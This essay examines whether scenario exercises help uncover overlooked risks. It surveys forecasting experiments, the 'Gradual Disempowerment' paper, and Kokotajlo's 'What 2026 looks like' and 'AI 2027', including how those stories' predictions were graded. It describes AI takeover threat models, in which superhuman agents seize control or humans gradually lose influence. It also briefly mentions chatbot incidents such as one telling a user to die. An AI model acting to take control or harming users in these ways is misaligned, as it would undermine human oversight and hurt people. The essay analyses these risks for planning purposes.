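*Multiple Scenario Development* (Schoemaker, 1993) tested whether scenarios make people less overconfident. MBA students forecast quantities such as a company's profit margin and gave a range around each forecast. After working with scenarios, they widened their ranges. Schoemaker suggested that scenarios counteract overconfidence through another bias, the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a detailed story more likely than one of its parts. For example, they may rate "a war closes a shipping route and oil prices double" as more probable than "oil prices double". A story that seems more plausible than it should can therefore persuade someone to widen a range that was too narrow.

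The experiment had no control group, so the students might have widened their ranges simply because someone asked them twice. Kuhn and Sniezek used a control group in 1996 and found the opposite. Psychology students who had read scenarios were more confident in their long-range forecasts of things like Chicago's murder rate.

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies political forecasting, found a more serious problem, which was that imagining scenarios made experts' forecasts less accurate. Bet On It's *Mind Wide Open* describes how he had experts imagine various futures for Canada, including its breakup, and for the Japanese economy. Before the exercise, each expert's probabilities added up to about 100 percent. Afterwards, the average total for Canada was 158 percent. Spelling out possibilities made them seem more likely, as support theory would predict. The experts also raised their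 estimates for events that then did not happen.

Dividing every estimate by 1.58 would bring the total back to 100 percent and reduce a 40 percent estimate to about 25. But it would not correct any extra weight the experts gave to the most vivid stories. The error was largest among specialists who were open to many ideas, while people with one firm theory tended to dismiss odd possibilities. An organizer would probably most want to invite the open-minded specialists, since they may produce the best scenarios. She should let them write the scenarios and ask other people to estimate the probabilities.

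Phadnis and colleagues studied experts making real decisions in three one-day workshops at American transportation agencies. The experts judged possible investments, such as highways and rail lines, using a 30-year horizon. Each expert answered a questionnaire, read one randomly assigned scenario and discussed it with others who had read the same one. Everyone then saw all the scenarios.

| Workshop | Judgments compared | Changed after all the scenarios | Confidence |
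|---|---|---|---|
| State transportation department | 343 | 55% | "Highly certain" in 46% of judgments both before and after |
| Ocean port | 285 | 69% | Average of 81% both before and after |

The scenarios therefore did not make the experts more or less confident overall, though many judgments changed. Some would probably have changed anyway, and these workshops had no control group either to show how many. The direction of change is more informative, and the researchers examined it at the port after the experts had discussed only one scenario. When a group had found an investment useful in its scenario, 63 percent of the changed judgments about it became more favorable, compared with 47 percent of changed judgments overall. But the experts had helped decide which investments were useful, so their colleagues' arguments may have influenced them as much as the scenario did. Experts who had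 been certain beforehand changed only 37 percent of their judgments, compared with 71 percent overall.

In the third workshop, 27 experts at a federal agency chose between fixed projects and more flexible ways to invest. They chose the least flexible option 65 percent of the time before the scenarios and 50 percent afterwards. This is the most encouraging result for the problem of omissions, because a flexible plan is more likely to cope with a future that nobody described.

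All of these experiments measured how people judged probabilities or plans. None counted how many overlooked risks a scenario exercise uncovered, so the case for using scenarios to find omissions depends on examples.

### Gradual disempowerment

A scenario can include what a short list entry usually leaves out, such as the order of events, the effect of one change on another, and harm that builds up too slowly to have a date. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a danger that depends on all three. It argues that humanity could permanently lose control of its future without a sudden jump in AI's abilities or any AI system plotting to take over.

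Their argument starts from the observation that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people. About 60 percent of American GDP goes to labor, and the wages let workers influence what companies produce. Governments need taxpayers, and even dictators need soldiers who will obey. If AI can do this work better and more cheaply, companies that keep humans in charge will lose business to those that don't. Workers will lose income and the power to strike. A government funded by taxes on AI companies will have less reason to listen to its citizens, as already happens in some states funded by oil.

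Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income would keep people fed but make them dependent on a government that no longer depended on them. Meanwhile, the companies could use their profits to influence laws and public opinion. A catalog with separate entries for unemployment, corporate lobbying and weakened democracy would include most parts of this scenario, but it would not show that a remedy for unemployment could weaken democracy further.

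The process could also look like success for a long time. In the milder version, people are richer than today but have less and less say in how the economy works. In the worse version, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until people cannot afford necessities. If human influence fell by 5 percent a year, no single year would look like an emergency, but only about 21 percent would be left after 30 years (0.95³⁰). The decline would also be unlikely to reach OpenAI's single-incident threshold for severe harm.

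One objection to the scenario is that labor's share of American GDP has stayed close to 60 percent for over a century, through several waves of automation. Kulveit and colleagues answer that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to move into more complex work, while AI may compete with people at nearly all mental work. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) challenges the assumption in such scenarios that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. Mass unemployment might, for instance, lead to unrest that stops companies from building data centers. Kulveit and colleagues also admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing the outcome. A finance ministry could still act on their paper by tracking how much of its revenue comes from wages and treating a steep fall as a warning.

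At least one catalog included the idea within seven months. In August 2025, Chin's *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* included an entry for gradual loss of control, with a flowchart based on a gradual disempowerment scenario. Chin's catalog was added to the MIT AI Risk Repository that December. A paper about a single risk usually has to reach the repository through someone else's catalog.

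Chin's flowchart keeps only the economic part of the scenario. It leads from capable AI to its widespread use, then to lost jobs and people who cannot afford to live. It leaves out the effects on governments and culture, which Kulveit and colleagues used to explain why people might fail to stop the process.

### "What 2026 Looks Like"

Scenarios can also be compared with events once their dates have passed. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 looks like*, a story about the next five years of AI. Kokotajlo observes that most authors know the ending of a story and arrange events to reach it. He instead wrote the most plausible 2022 he could, assumed that it had happened, wrote 2023, and so on.

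Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, went through the results with him.

| The 2021 story | What happened |
|---|---|
| AI companies earn enough in 2023 to cover training costs of over $100 million | OpenAI's revenue reached a rate of about $2 billion a year |
| The US and China fight over chips in 2024 | The US restricted exports in 2022 |
| The chip shortage eases in 2024 | It got worse |
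| Propaganda and censorship by AI split the internet into political camps by 2026 | This mostly did not happen |
| By 2025, models "think" for longer and work in groups before answering | Companies built reasoning models and teams of agents |
| Agents learn partly by playing games such as Diplomacy | They trained on math, coding and web research |
| AI assistants arrive in 2026, and hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots | The assistants arrived, and Kokotajlo puts the number of users in the billions |

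Some of what Kokotajlo described was missing from official lists. The European Commission's draft AI Act, published four months earlier, had no category for general-purpose models, though his scenario was full of them. He also described groups of cooperating models four years before the MIT repository added multi-agent risk.

However, most of his successes were about technology and business. The main social harm in the story was propaganda, which he got largely wrong, and it was also the harm that many other people were worried about in 2021. Kokotajlo told Collier that he had extended that year's arguments over how technology companies moderated political speech. Writing a detailed story evidently did not protect him from salience. (He is still unsure how much AI propaganda there is, since the people who run it do not publish their results.)

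The story did lead him to one unusual question. When he reached the years in which everyone had a chatbot, he realized that people would ask the chatbots about their feelings and that companies would have to decide how the chatbots should answer. Companies later adopted different policies on this. He does not claim credit for foreseeing that people would post their strangest conversations online, where they could become training data for later models.

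The graders were hardly neutral. Collier's article is an interview with Kokotajlo. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says he "got it all right", then lists some exceptions, and its author worked with him on his next scenario. Kokotajlo also admits that some of the predictions were too vague to score. The essay is well known partly because its predictions turned out well, so a fairer test would grade every story from the workshop he wrote it for.

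### "AI 2027"

In April 2025, Kokotajlo and several colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*. In this scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain uses its AI models to speed up its own research. By the end of 2027, it has superhuman agents capable of taking control from humanity.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own scenario's predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They found that measurable quantities had progressed about 65 percent as fast as predicted, and in July they raised that figure to about 75 percent. The best score on a standard coding test in mid-2025 was 74.5 percent, below the predicted 85 percent. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The leading company in the story was 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals, but the AI Futures Project put the real lead at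 2 months or less.

The overall score depends on how the graders combined the predictions. Seven of the 15 were about computing power, so the graders averaged within categories first, which gave 65 percent. Averaging the individual predictions would have given 75 percent. The graders' baseline also affected the results. In a discussion of an outside assessment by Second Thoughts, one grader explained that a very low score for AI's help with research mostly reflected a change in their estimate of how much AI had been helping at the start.

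Most of the qualitative predictions proved accurate. Agents were impressive but unreliable, and models gave more help with hacking and biological weapons. The authors had expected no unprompted incidents in 2025 as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, when one chatbot told a user to die. They list xAI's Grok calling itself "MechaHitler" as a possible exception.

Few of the harms in *AI 2027* were new to catalogs, and OpenAI's safety framework already tracked several of them. The scenario adds more about where the danger arises, because its worst problems develop inside a company, in models that staff are using for research, before the stage that most of the MIT repository's entries cover. The summer 2026 incidents partly matched this, since they involved agents in development or testing. A national emergency planner would have had a reason to ask about such agents after reading *AI 2027*, but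 not after reading Britain's list of acute risks.

### The November 2026 update

The authors pushed their forecasts later during 2025. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that could replace a company's programmers earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made only small changes in August.

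METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and that AI had caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7, which was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In November all of them forecast that AI able to replace the best human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

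The new figure matters for the scenario because the whole plot depends on AI speeding up AI research. It does not directly reverse the earlier grade, since it covers one quantity at one company and the grade averaged many quantities at several companies. METR also would not have been surprised by a total speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

After writing the story, the authors built a mathematical model. Less than three months before the update, even its most aggressive version gave less than a 4 percent chance of an acceleration this large by November. The story was closer on this point than the model. Lifland and colleagues could not firmly conclude why the model was wrong.

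Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against the previous 18 months of AI progress and found that experienced forecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI researchers underestimated it less, and company leaders were a little too optimistic. Unlike most people, *AI 2027* overestimated progress in 2025. For somebody compiling a list of threat models, including a scenario that happens a year later than predicted is still more useful than leaving it out, though a planner who acts too early may waste money.

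### When a story becomes the next salient risk

A vivid scenario can draw attention away from risks that nobody has written a story about. It can also seem more likely than it is. If a story has ten steps, and each has an 80 percent chance of following from the ones before, the whole story has only about an 11 percent chance of happening (0.8¹⁰). Kokotajlo accepts that a full story is much less likely than a single prediction. He defends writing full stories because doing so can expose gaps in the plot, or show that a seemingly absurd future consists of ordinary steps. Stories also help people who disagree about abstractions such as "fast takeoff" find out what the other side expects.

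A scenario can be useful to a catalog's editor even if only part of it comes true. She can give each step that would call for a different response its own entry and estimate its probability separately. This reduces the bias, but it can also remove the connections between steps, as when Chin's flowchart kept only the economic part of gradual disempowerment.

Well-known stories seem to influence what people study. Kulveit and colleagues write that misuse of AI and abrupt AI takeovers have motivated most work on existential risk, and they present their own scenario as a neglected alternative. They have an interest in saying so, but their account fits the worry that well-known scenarios crowd out others. *AI 2027* has had some influence too. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey that helps track "something akin to an 'AI 2027 worldview'", in which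 automated research leads to a surge in AI's abilities. According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo testified in September 2026 before a US Senate subcommittee whose subjects include disaster management.

None of this proves that other risks lost attention as a result. To test that, someone could compare editions of the same catalogs from before and after April 2025 and record which entries grew, shrank or disappeared. If entries about AI takeover grew while unrelated entries stayed the same, the story would have added to the catalogs without displacing other risks. Funding would need a separate check because budgets, unlike catalogs, are limited.

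Governments have used similar exercises, with less visible effect on their lists. Britain's workshops for the *Chronic Risks Analysis* came after the government had classed AI as a chronic risk, so at most they changed how officials described it. It is unclear whether an AI scenario exercise has changed any government's register of emergencies. Organizers could make this easier to check by recording which entry each scenario should add or change, then asking the register's editors a year later what they did about it.
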